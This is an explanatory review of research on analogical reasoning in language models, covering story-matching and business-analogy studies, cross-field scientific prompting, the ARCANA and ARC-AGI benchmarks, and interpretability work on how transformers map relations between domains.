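With a hint, the students' recall was still only 20% to 40%, but their precision was 70% to 75%. Nearly all the models had 100% recall with a hint, and most were less precise than the students, although the reasoning models came close. Sen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which people often overlook good analogies but seldom misuse bad ones, and models do the opposite. They suggest that managers use models to propose analogies and people to choose among them.

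The trade-off depends on the hint. Without the hint, recall was close to zero for every model except Gemma 3, which scored 100%. The other seven models had the right story in the same conversation but did not report using it. So "seldom overlook" does not describe what most of the models in the study do unprompted.

Even the perfect recall with a hint may overstate the models' ability. The hint suggests using a story, and a model that then reports using both stories every time gets a perfect recall score even if neither story influenced its answer. Sen and colleagues suspect a similar problem, which they call a demand effect, where the models treat the hint as an instruction to produce an analogy. The measure also relies on self-report, and both people and models can be wrong about what led them to an answer.

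The low recall without a hint is ambiguous for a different reason. Models often recognised survivorship bias in the human-resources problem without a hint, but few reported using the dolphin story that the experimenters had planted. They had probably met the idea many times in training and did not need the story to recall it. If so, they retrieved useful knowledge from another source. A test that counts only uses of the planted story misses this kind of retrieval, which is probably more important outside the laboratory.

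In the trials with a hint, 84 model answers, about a third of the total, applied the wrong story. Some relied on a shared word. For example, the radiation story has targeted beams, so the answer proposed targeted training programmes for the staff. The reasoning models more often made a subtler mistake. Because the story splits one beam into several, they concluded that each department should have its own training. This argument is coherent but has nothing to do with the flaw in the pilot study, and a manager would probably find it harder to catch than an error based on a shared word.

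### When the wrong story looks right

Story-matching tests involve no retrieval, because the solver sees a source story and two candidates and chooses the better analogy. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) used 18 sets of stories from Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus's 1993 study. In one source story, a teacher sets fire to the principal's office in revenge after learning that he has raised his own salary but will not raise hers. Both candidates are about a sailor called McGhee, a captain who takes a holiday, and some dynamite. In the true analogy, the captain goes on holiday and makes the crew stay aboard, so McGhee blows up the captain's cabin. In the false one, McGhee attacks the cabin out of impatience, and the crew then have to stay aboard to repair the ship. The two candidates have nearly the same people and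 events, so the solver has to pay attention to what caused what.

People chose correctly 84.7% of the time. GPT-4o scored 82.3% and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models scored 85.4%, while the smaller model from each family scored between 65% and 70%. All four scored higher when the question included model-written hints about the stories. The two larger models rose to 88.5% and 91.5%, both above the human score.

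There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. The stories have been in print since 1993, so the models may have seen them in training, as Inani and colleagues acknowledge. The template for writing hints also put the true analogy first, which may have helped. BERT, an older language model that the researchers used only to measure how similar two texts were, rated the true analogy as closer to the source in 78% of the sets. Its margins were small, but a solver could evidently get most of these 18 items right without following cause and effect in the stories.

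Lewis and Mitchell had already altered story problems of this kind to see whether the scores would change. They swapped the order of the two candidates and reworded the correct story so that it looked less like the source. According to Inani and colleagues, GPT-4 was right 89% of the time when the correct story came first and 61% when it came second, while order made no difference to people. Rewording lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. The order effect is the more damaging result because the position of an answer has nothing to do with analogy.

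In both of those studies, the two candidates look about equally like the source. Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2024), in *ARN*, made a larger test in which surface similarity can favour the wrong answer. They used short stories that volunteers or paid contributors had written to illustrate proverbs, and they counted two stories as analogous if they illustrated the same proverb. Either candidate could be near, with characters, actions or places like those in the source story, or far, with few such similarities. In the hardest version, the correct story is far and the wrong one is near. Here is an example:

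- **Source.** Johnny has too many projects and too little time. He is stressed but keeps working as hard as he can. His boss notices and offers him a raise and his choice of future projects.
- **First candidate.** A woman spends days in bed crying after a relationship ends. A friend persuades her to go to a party, where she meets someone. Tomorrow is their second anniversary.
- **Second candidate.** A man has worked hard for ten years without a raise. He finds the courage to ask his boss for one. The boss refuses, and the man decides to stop trying.

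The second candidate shares a job, a boss, hard work and a raise with the source. To see past these, the solver has to describe each event by its part in the story:

| Part in the story | Johnny | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship | Too much work | The end of a relationship | Ten years without a raise |
| Response | Keeps working | Goes to the party | Asks for a raise |
| Outcome | Reward | A lasting relationship | Refusal |

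The woman's story, like Johnny's, ends well after a bad time. The man's story ends the opposite way, so the first candidate is correct. Khojasteh and colleagues analyse this example similarly, contrasting the man's rejection with Johnny's reward.

The match is looser than in Gentner's account of analogy. Johnny's effort earns him the raise, but the woman goes to the party reluctantly and is lucky. A solver who insisted on the same chain of causes might reasonably reject both candidates. Even so, two research assistants who tried a sample of the items agreed with the intended answers 96% of the time, so people can tell what the task requires.

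The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%. The last column is for a program that simply picked the candidate whose text was more similar to the source:

| Correct story / wrong story | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near / far | 98.6 | 94.0 | 88.1 | 84.3 |
| Near / near | 97.2 | 92.5 | 81.3 | 71.5 |
| Far / far | 96.8 | 57.1 | 50.4 | 12.6 |
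| Far / near | 91.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 1.0 |

GPT-4's score of 29% is well below chance, which means that the look-alike story misled it. The prompt instructed it to compare the stories' messages, so the instructions don't explain the low score. The 1% score for text similarity is less surprising, because Sourati and colleagues used the same kind of program to pick correct stories that were as unlike the source as possible.

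The answer format probably hurt performance. The prompt asked the model to name a story and then explain its choice, so it had to answer before doing any visible reasoning. In at least one of its errors, GPT-4 named the wrong story but gave an explanation that fit the correct one. When Sourati and colleagues gave the GPT models worked examples and had them identify each story's message before choosing, the models' scores on far analogies rose by up to 30 percentage points.

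Khojasteh and colleagues tested two newer but much smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on lists of events taken from the same stories. On far analogies the models scored 52% and 42%, and step-by-step reasoning did not help. Small models evidently still have this weakness, but these results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, which have far more capacity and training in reasoning.

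Models do better when the prompt shows them a relation and they only have to apply it. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, gave people and models puzzles that link words to symbols. If *square* goes with C C C, *rectangle* with c c c and *circle* with C C, then *oval* should go with c c. Harder puzzles required working out which properties mattered, such as how many legs an animal has and whether it is a mammal. The best models matched people on these tasks, and the top model did better than people on some of the harder ones. But in the shape puzzles, changing the order of the lines or adding an irrelevant line, such as one about a pillow, reduced models' performance more than people's.

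### Borrowing methods for scientific problems

A scientist looking for an analogy can draw on any method from any other field, instead of choosing between two given stories, and part of the difficulty is thinking of one that colleagues have not already tried. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026) tested a way of prompting models to find such analogies, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on 50 biomedical research problems.

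The method has two steps. First, the model lists the objects in the problem and the relations among them, then looks for a problem in another field with some of the same relations. Second, it uses that analogy to search the other field for a method. For example, the model compared an implant that releases a cancer drug into the body to an underground storage tank leaking into groundwater. In both cases, a fixed source releases a substance into an uneven medium, where the substance spreads out and some of it is carried away. The model then proposed adapting software that hydrologists use to predict the spread of pollution.

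Shen and colleagues compared this method with two simpler prompts, one that asked only for solutions and another that asked for solutions from other fields but not for an analogy. The second comparison is more useful because it separates the effect of spelling out the relations from the effect of telling the model to look in other fields.

Telling the models to draw on other fields added surprisingly little variety to their suggestions. The researchers collected 150 suggestions for each problem and measured variety with a score that can be read as the number of distinct items in a set. With the plain prompt, the suggestions came from the equivalent of 2.6 fields, and the instruction to use other fields raised this only to 2.8. The analogy prompt roughly doubled the number of fields, and it also roughly doubled the variety of solutions compared with the cross-field prompt. The models had learned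 about hundreds of fields in training but kept using the same few until they had a description of what to look for.

The researchers rated each analogy from 0 to 10 on three scales, using a language model as the judge:

| Scale | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Structural depth | Vague or superficial matches between objects | Matches that give deep insight into the shared structure |
| Domain distance | The same or closely related fields | Very different fields with no obvious overlap |
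| Novelty | A common or obvious analogy | A highly original one |

The analogy prompt scored about 7 for distance, compared with 2 to 3 for the plain prompt, and it scored highest for novelty. It made little difference to structural depth, which was between 7 and 8.6 for every kind of prompt. Depth is the scale closest to what psychologists mean by a good analogy, but it is the least reliable of the three. When biomedical AI researchers compared pairs of analogies, they agreed with the judge 89% of the time on distance and 76% on novelty, but only 60% on depth. They also agreed with one another on depth less often than expected by chance. The results are therefore good evidence that the models drew on more distant ideas, but weak evidence about how well those ideas fitted.

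The solutions were also more novel. A proposal counted as novel if a second judge, given the ten most relevant papers from a literature search, decided that nobody had yet applied that method to that problem.

| Model | Plain prompt | Other fields | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 27% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 38% | 69% |

Four biomedical AI researchers compared solutions from the analogy prompt with solutions from the cross-field prompt. They judged the analogy solution more novel 78% of the time, but considered only 67% of the analogy solutions reasonable, compared with 86% of the cross-field solutions. They often disagreed about which analogy solutions were reasonable, perhaps because an idea from a distant field is harder to judge at first glance.

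Shen and colleagues therefore put four of the ideas into practice, using a coding agent for most of the work. The most unusual idea came from chess programs, which often value a piece differently depending on its square and adjust these values between the opening and the endgame. The model applied this to short strands of genetic material that researchers are developing as drugs, where the effect of a pattern depends on its position in the strand. Adding position values to a simple predictor improved it on most of the datasets, and a version that also used standard features achieved the best published result on two of six.

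Another idea came from economics, where people in different circumstances respond differently to the same policy. The language model proposed using a mixture model, which treats a population as several groups, to predict how individual cells respond to a drug. Adding the mixture model to an existing predictor cut the error in the predicted spread of responses from 1.65 to 0.13, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. On its own, the mixture model was much worse at predicting which genes would respond. Mixture models are a general statistical tool that biologists already use, so the analogy is less distant than its origin in economics suggests.

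One of the other two ideas beat 14 existing methods at detecting communication between cells, on one of two measures. The other, a method for separating signals between the two halves of a mouse's brain, mostly agreed with the published approach. All four ideas show that an analogy from a model can lead to something that works, but not how often, because the researchers picked one promising idea for each problem. They had also told the model where existing methods fell short, and identifying those shortcomings is a substantial part of finding a useful analogy.

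### An invention from 1942

In *Human analogical guidance amplifies LLM performance through cross-domain knowledge activation*, Larraz and Corma Canós (2026) asked whether a model could reinvent a historical breakthrough, fluid catalytic cracking, if a person supplied the analogy. Refineries use this process, introduced in 1942, to turn heavy oil into petrol. The catalyst, which speeds up the reaction, is ground to a fine powder and suspended in hot vapour so that it flows almost like a liquid. The study used Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model with about 7 billion parameters. In each of 250 trials, a search system gave the model technical literature from before 1936.

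The model received the same documents with and without guidance, and they contained the relevant physics, so any difference had to come from how it used them. Guidance in the form of analogies increased its success tenfold. Without guidance, 90% of the answers discussed managing heat, a standard concern in oil refining, and none used Stokes' law, which describes how fast small particles settle in a fluid. With guidance, 5% discussed heat and 90% used Stokes' law.

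Larraz and Corma Canós conclude that guidance activates knowledge that the model has but does not use on its own. They also altered the model's internal activity at a middle layer. The model succeeded 80% of the time after a mild change but never after a stronger one, and no form of guidance restored its success. This suggests that guidance works only when the model's normal processing is intact, though a strong enough disturbance might disrupt almost any task.

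A bigger concern is that the model may already have known the answer. The 1936 limit applied only to the documents. Qwen-2.5-7B dates from 2024, and its training data almost certainly included descriptions of fluid catalytic cracking, which modern refining textbooks cover. The researchers looked for terms that would have been out of place before 1936 and found none in the 250 answers. But they did not count words such as "fluidized" in the model's proposed solutions, because they regarded these as its own innovation, although a model remembering the process would use the same words.

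The tenfold gain is therefore real, but its cause is uncertain. The guidance may have helped the model work out the process from older physics, or it may have helped the model retrieve a process described in its training data. Testing a model trained only on text from before 1936 would show which. Either way, testing this model without guidance would have badly underestimated what it could produce with a knowledgeable person's help.

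### Which step is hardest for models

Finding a source without help looks like the weakest of the three steps. Seven of the eight models in Sen and colleagues' study made almost no reported use of a story they had just summarised. Shen and colleagues' models stayed within a few fields even when told to leave them, and Qwen did not use helpful physics in its own documents. A fairly small prompt changed the result in each case, so the models usually had the relevant knowledge.

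Choosing among sources is the next hardest step, and reasoning models seem to have improved most at it. GPT-4 wrongly chose look-alike stories more than two-thirds of the time on the hardest items, while the later reasoning models in the business study, given a hint, were nearly as precise as people. Applying a source is the easiest step, as it is for people in most of these experiments. The reasoning models solved most of the business problems once they had a hint, and models could transfer a relation from words to symbols about as well as people.

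Much of the evidence comes from older or smaller models:

| Study | Step tested | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Sourati and colleagues; Lewis and Mitchell | Choosing | GPT-4 and earlier or smaller models |
| Inani and colleagues | Choosing | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, from 2024 |
| Khojasteh and colleagues | Choosing | Two small models, from 2024 and 2025 |
| Sen and colleagues | All three | Eight models, from 2023 to mid-2025 |
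| Larraz and Corma Canós | Applying, with the analogy supplied | One small model, from 2024 |
| Shen and colleagues | Finding and applying, with a method supplied | Three models, from late 2025 |

The low scores on far analogies in stories should be treated as out of date, at least for large models. The evidence on finding a source is somewhat newer but harder to interpret, because most of it measures whether a model uses what is in the prompt, which reveals little about what it can draw from training. At least one later model has drawn on its training to solve a hard problem, using tools from a distant part of mathematics to disprove the unit distance conjecture, a previously open question in geometry.

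## Grid puzzles built from real-world objects

*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) tests far analogy with 200 coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle's rule comes from something in the real world, such as melting ice, a pulley or a cat. The solver sees only the grids and has to recall the source. In results published in October 2026, people did better with one attempt than any of four leading models did with twelve. Chen and colleagues concluded that far analogy remains an open problem for language models.

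### The ARC format

ARCANA uses the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares, where the same unstated rule turns each input grid into its output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. In one ARC task, the rule is to copy a small pattern to the places marked by purple squares. Chen and colleagues compare the format to two-dimensional letter-string puzzles.

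The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. Its puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is or what it means for one shape to be inside another (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). The foundation, which runs the tests, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The rules in ARC-AGI-2 have more steps, and people take about 300 seconds per task instead of 30.

Chen and colleagues class both sets as mostly near analogy, because the solver can find the rule by comparing surface features such as colour, shape, position and number. They found only two public tasks with an obvious real-world source. Both look like flowing water, and one inspired ARCANA.

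This distinction is reasonable, but it applies to only one part of the puzzle. In ARCANA, the example grids resemble the test grids as closely as they do in ARC. The distant analogy is between a glass of ice and an arrangement of coloured squares, and the format does not require a solver to make it.

### How a cake becomes a grid

To make a task, Chen and colleagues start with a familiar source, such as rings threaded onto a column, and reduce it to a few concepts, in this case movement, three dimensions and one thing hiding another. They then look for other sources with the same concepts, such as candles that burn down on a cake and reveal the icing behind them. Other tasks come from gears, levers, sunsets, fireworks, sushi and the Doppler effect, the change in a sound's pitch as the object making it moves past. A typical task has three to five example pairs and one or two test grids.

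A grid can show only part of its source, so the designers keep the details that matter to the rule and drop the rest. Sometimes they add a detail. In a task about electric charge, green squares move along wires from one container to another. Each wire carries one square per time step if the container at the other end has room.

Different sources can lead to the same answer. In the cat task, the solver has to colour a cat's eyes, ears and tail red, and people who thought they were looking at little devils could still get it right. When two rules fit all the examples, Chen and colleagues choose the one they think people would find more natural. In a clock task, they prefer "turn the hour hand" to "turn the pointer on the right-hand dial". This way of choosing probably gives people a slight advantage over models.

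### Melting ice, step by step

In the first of the melting tasks, teal squares are ice, red squares are hot water and blue squares are cold water. The simplified grid below illustrates the rule with a container four squares wide. In it, I stands for ice, H for hot water, C for cold water and a dash for an empty square.

| Row | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | – I I – | – – – – |
| 2 | – I I – | C C C C |
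| 3 | H H H H | C C C C |
| 4 (bottom) | H H H H | C C C C |

1. Find the condition for melting. Ice melts only if it touches hot water, so this block melts. A block that touched only cold water would stay as it is.
2. Change the colours. The melted ice and the hot water both become cold water.
3. Count the squares. There are 4 squares of ice and 8 of hot water, so there must be 12 squares of cold water.
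4. Draw the water with a level surface. In a container four squares wide, 12 squares fill three rows.

Detailed knowledge of physics could get in the way here. Real ice takes up about 9% more space than the water it melts into, so 4 squares of ice would leave roughly 3.7 squares of water, which the grid can't show. Real ice can also melt slowly in cold water. The solver has to assume that the amount of water stays the same and ignore differences in density.

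Recognising ice is not enough to solve the task, because ARCANA has other melting tasks with different rules. In one, ice melts only in sunlight, and in another, only if there is no light-blocking glass above it. The source suggests what kind of rule to look for, but the solver has to compare the examples to find the one that applies.

### People and models on the same puzzles

Chen and colleagues recruited 80 undergraduates at Chinese universities and collected 1,659 responses, with at least six people assigned to each task. Participants drew their answers in an online editor and wrote a sentence about what each puzzle reminded them of. They could submit only once, but they had up to 120 hours and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Under strict scoring, where every square had to be right, 58.35% of their answers were correct. 93.5% of the tasks were solved by at least two people, so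 few of the puzzles were impossible.

The four models received the grids as tables of numbers and made 12 attempts at each task, three with each of four prompts. Two of these prompts also included pictures of the grids and told the model that the rule might be analogous to something in real life. The table gives strict scores, along with how often each model named a suitable source:

| | Solved within 12 attempts | Correct on a single attempt | Suitable source named |
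|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 48.33% | 17.03% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.19% | 8.57% | 91.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.66% | 4.39% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.18% | 1.71% | 37.5% |
| People | – | 58.35% | – |

The first column gives the headline result, pass@12, which is the share of problems solved at least once in 12 attempts. People had only one attempt, so this comparison favours the models. On single attempts, GPT 5.2 was right less than a third as often as people.

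Chen and colleagues also put the models at a disadvantage by leaving reasoning effort at each model's default, which may have especially hurt Claude Opus 4.5's score. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that this model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 with up to 64,000 thinking tokens. On ARCANA it used about 169,000 tokens per task across all its attempts, or roughly 14,000 per attempt, while GPT 5.2 used more than three times as many. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but Claude's 7% on ARCANA is probably well below what it could have scored. More tokens do not guarantee a higher score, though, since Grok used about 2.5 million per task and solved less than half as many tasks as GPT 5.2.

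The models also had to write out the whole answer grid, number by number, without running any code. People could copy, fill and rotate shapes, and compare their answer with the input side by side. Drawing the grid is therefore an auxiliary demand, and it seems to have affected Gemini most. When Chen and colleagues also accepted answers with small slips, such as the right pattern one column out of place, Gemini's score rose from 29% to 43%, the human score from 58% to 69%, and GPT 5.2's only from 48% to 51%.

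One author judged all the responses, so nobody could check whether a second person would have agreed. This matters little for the strict scores, because an answer either matches the correct grid or does not, but it matters much more for the slips and for whether a model named a suitable source.

The models' age is a bigger problem for judging current models. All four came out in late 2025, about a year before the paper, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 have more than doubled since then. ARCANA shows that these models, with these settings, were worse than students at this kind of puzzle, but it is weak evidence that the leading models of late 2026 still are.

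### Naming the source and solving the puzzle

If the puzzles depend on far analogy, solvers who find the source should do better. Human responses that described the source correctly were also more likely to have a correct grid, with a correlation of 0.39. The odds of a correct grid were about 26 times higher when the description was correct, with a plausible range of 14 to 46.

The scoring method accounts for some of this link. Chen and colleagues accepted a description only if it captured the rule, so a person who had not found the rule could hardly get credit for the analogy. Participants could also write the description after drawing the grid, so some may have solved the puzzle first and then thought of something it resembled.

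The three pulley tasks are the most favourable evidence of transfer in models. In a pulley system, one part can move a fixed multiple of the distance another part moves, and a solver who recognises the pulleys knows to look for that ratio. Gemini recognised the pulleys in all three tasks and solved two, while GPT 5.2 recognised them in none and solved none.

Three tasks are a very small sample, and the pattern does not hold across the whole set. Gemini was the best at naming sources, with a suitable one for nine tasks in ten, yet GPT 5.2 solved far more puzzles. Gemini's main difficulty was evidently turning the source into an exact grid. Grok named fewer than half as many sources as Claude but solved more than twice as many puzzles.

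That figure comes from prompts that told models to look for something in real life, an instruction equivalent to the hint in the fortress experiments. It therefore does not show that Gemini would find sources unprompted. Gemini may also have benefited from favouring broad ideas. It used the word "gravity" in its descriptions of 59 of the 200 tasks, compared with 7 in the human descriptions, and it sometimes did so when the task had nothing to do with gravity.

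The hint did not clearly help the models solve more puzzles. All four models did slightly worse with it. GPT 5.2, for example, solved 38.28% of the puzzles with the two plain prompts and 37.32% with the two that mentioned analogy. However, the prompts with the hint also included the pictures, which may have been a distraction, and Chen and colleagues did not test the hint by itself.

A system called ConceptSIR supplies the analogy in another way. Gemini proposes several possible sources, GPT 5.2 writes a program for each one, and the models revise the programs after seeing where the output is wrong. The system was tested on 17 tasks, most of them very hard for the models, and solved 9. GPT 5.2 alone had solved 7 of the 17 in its 12 attempts, so the overall gain was small.

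Two of the nine were tasks that none of the four models had solved alone. One involved light bending as it passes through different materials. GPT 5.2 had described it vaguely, in terms of light bouncing and slowing down, but wrote a correct program after Gemini proposed tracing a ray through a room. The other involved burning candles, with light and shadow around them. Even with the right source, a program fitted every example but deleted all the candles from the test grid. Further revision produced the correct rule, in which each candle burns down by a fixed number of squares. ConceptSIR adds code and feedback as well as analogies, so these cases show that a better analogy can help, but not how much of the gain comes from the analogy.

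A solver can also succeed without the analogy. The most abstract ARCANA task is based on Kepler's second law, according to which a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. In the grids, purple squares mark the area swept out, and the output has as many of them as the input. Someone who notices this can solve the puzzle without thinking of planets. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many readers will consider the task far-fetched, and only one of the six people who tried it succeeded.

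Whether a model gets the grid right is therefore poor evidence of whether it has made a far analogy. The descriptions are more informative, although they depend on one person's judgement. They suggest that some models from late 2025 could already connect an abstract pattern with a distant source when prompted to look for one.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the example grids with games. The solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. It isn't told what the keys do or how to win, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then use them to get through a series of levels, each building on the last. There are 135 games, 25 of them public.

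The designers tried to make prior knowledge as useless as possible. They avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go", and they rejected games that resembled existing ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it.

Scores depend on how many actions the solver needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)². With a baseline of 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester at about 48% on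 the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading model scored even 1%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models, which still scored below 1%. A common failure was mistaking unfamiliar games for similar-looking ones, such as Tetris, Pong and Sokoban, and wasting actions testing the rules of those games. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as the brick-breaking game Breakout. As with the look-alike stories that misled GPT-4, surface similarity led the models to the wrong analogy.

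The models also carried mistakes from one level to the next. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The error did no harm until the second level, which required matching shapes and pushing them. Claude then developed a new wrong theory from the old one and never recovered.

Part of the trouble was that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its earlier reasoning. OpenAI found that the testing software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and eventually its oldest moves as well, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it off, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its score suggested, but ARC Prize later saw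 the same effect with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on private games was 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes and 99.9% when it also kept its reasoning.

With that second setup, GPT-6 Astra also beat the human baseline, using fewer actions on 96% of levels at its highest reasoning effort. It took notes in its own compact code, recording where things were, what each control did and which steps to take next.

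### Current scores, and what they measure

The leading models now solve nearly everything in both tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores for November 2026, with two smaller models for comparison:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October) | 61.3% | 2.82% |

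Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast. The best score was still 30.16% in late July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Some of the increase since then probably comes from letting models keep their reasoning, since the score listed for GPT-6 was achieved in that setup.

High scores on ARC-AGI-2 may reflect near transfer from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation believes leading models have trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. As evidence, it describes a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers without any mention of ARC or of colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This shows that the model knew the format, but it doesn't show how much the model had practised. The test puzzles are private, so a model still has to work out each rule, but it may have already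 solved many puzzles of the same kind.

ARC-AGI-3 mostly measures fresh learning. A solver has to discover each game's rules by playing it, and the May recordings show that borrowing rules from a familiar game can be harmful. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that carries over no rules between games. It starts each game with an empty set of rules and uses Claude Opus 5 to build the set from the moves observed so far. It scored 100 on 23 of the 25 public games and at least 97.6 on the other two. The foundation considers the public games too easy and too widely available to measure progress, but the result shows that a model can learn these games without any record of the others.

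General methods still carry over. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) tested coding agents that could write a program to simulate each game and plan with it. With the newest models, every version of the system averaged at least 98.68 on the public games, including those that played without such a program. For the GPT-6.2 models, writing the program mainly reduced the number of actions. Building a simulation and checking its predictions is a practice from programming and science, so using it in an unfamiliar game is a kind of transfer. But the method suits almost any problem, much like GPT-4's use of code to look up letters in a shuffled alphabet.

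Developers could also have trained their models on similar games since the launch. The 110 private games make memorising particular levels less useful, but they do not rule out practice on the general format. A model can also get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 without retrieving a specific solution from a distant field. ARCANA comes closer to testing this kind of retrieval, but Chen and colleagues give no scores for any of the models that now lead the ARC tests.

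## How transformers carry a relation between domains

When a model's weights are public, researchers can look for an analogy in its computation. The model's outputs in ARCANA can't establish that it used the analogy, because it could produce a correct grid without using the idea of melting ice, and its written description is only a self-report.

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and starts with a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. A stack of layers then updates these lists, and the updated lists are called hidden states. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's hidden state to another's, so one word can affect how the model processes another.

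### What would count as reuse

A model that completes "hot is to cold as big is to" with "small" may not have used the first pair, because "big" and "small" often occur together. To show that the model reused a relation, researchers need to find an internal state that represents the relation, stays much the same when the words change, and affects the answer. In the main test, patching, researchers copy a hidden state from one prompt into the model's processing of another and check whether the answer changes as expected.

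*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama 3 70B completes patterns of arbitrary tokens. Each prompt gave two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and the start of a third, which the model completed correctly 95% of the time. To separate a token's role from its identity, the researchers compared sequences like "dog cup dog" and "cup dog dog". Both end in "dog", but the final "dog" repeats the first item in one sequence and the second item in the other. The researchers then copied the output of certain early attention heads between such prompts, a method called patching. This pushed the model towards the other pattern's answer, so those heads carried the token's role rather than the word itself. Heads in later layers predicted which role came next, and others then found the token that filled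 it.

This is good evidence that a model can separate structure from content. But the only relation involved is "same as", and the examples and the question look alike.

### A map between two invented domains

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, studied a harder task, in which a model has to match two whole domains. They defined an analogy as a functor, a term from category theory for a mapping from one domain to another that preserves the relations.

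Four entities are enough to show the idea. In the source domain, the sun outweighs the planet and the planet orbits the sun. In the target domain, the nucleus outweighs the electron and the electron orbits the nucleus. The map *F* sends the sun to the nucleus and the planet to the electron. It preserves structure because, for any two entities *x* and *y* in the source,

r(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) = r(*x*, *y*),

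where r is the relation from the first entity to the second. The planet orbits the sun, and *F*(planet) orbits *F*(sun). If *F* sent the sun to the electron instead, the nucleus would have to orbit the electron, so the relations alone determine the right match. This is a strict version of Gentner's structure-mapping, with no mismatches allowed.

The experiment used meaningless tokens, so the model could not rely on knowledge of physics:

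1. The researchers made 20 entities and split them into two domains of ten.
2. They gave every ordered pair in the first domain a random relation from a set of 10,000, then copied each relation to the matching pair in the second domain.
3. They trained a one-layer transformer on single relations, on chains of two relations, and on correspondences, in which a special token *f* means "the counterpart of".
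4. They held back a tenth of the chains and a tenth of the correspondences for testing.

Holding back a correspondence tests analogy, because the model must match an entity with a counterpart it has never seen it paired with. With ten pairs, each run has only one test item, but the ability to find the counterpart also appeared with 100 entities. The model first memorised the training facts, then completed new chains, and only later found held-back counterparts.

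Minegishi and colleagues found two components behind this ability. The first is aligned geometry. Before training, the embeddings of the two domains had no common arrangement, but afterwards they formed similar shapes, with counterparts in corresponding places. The second is a step that applies the map. The token *f* draws in information about the source entity through attention, and the model adds the two together, so that

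target ≈ source + *f*.

Here is how this works with invented embeddings of two numbers each, where *f* is (4, 0):

| Source entity | Embedding | Embedding plus *f* | Target entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | (1, 3) | (5, 3) | Nucleus |
| Planet | (2, 1) | (6, 1) | Electron |

Because the two domains have the same shape, a model that has learned *f* from the sun and the nucleus can find the electron without further training. The real embeddings had 128 numbers each, and the sums were only approximate.

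The researchers measured alignment by Dirichlet energy, here the sum of squared distances between counterparts. In the invented example, each pair is 4 apart, so the energy is 16 + 16 = 32. In the experiment, energy fell substantially before the model began to find missing counterparts. The match between *f* and the actual step from source to target improved along with accuracy. Both trends fit the explanation, but Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that they are correlations. Low energy also shows only that counterparts are close together, not that the same step connects every pair.

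### When the ability appears

Finding counterparts depended much more on the training conditions than completing chains did:

| Condition | Finding counterparts | Completing chains |
|---|---|---|
| More entities | Took much longer | Slowed along with memorisation |
| 90% of correspondences held back | Failed | Little affected |
| Many single relations removed | Failed | Held up well |
| Strong weight decay | Failed | Still succeeded |
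| Wider model | Best at middle widths | Improved steadily |

A moderate amount of weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's internal numbers small, helped the model find counterparts sooner. Larger batches (more examples per training step) generally did too.

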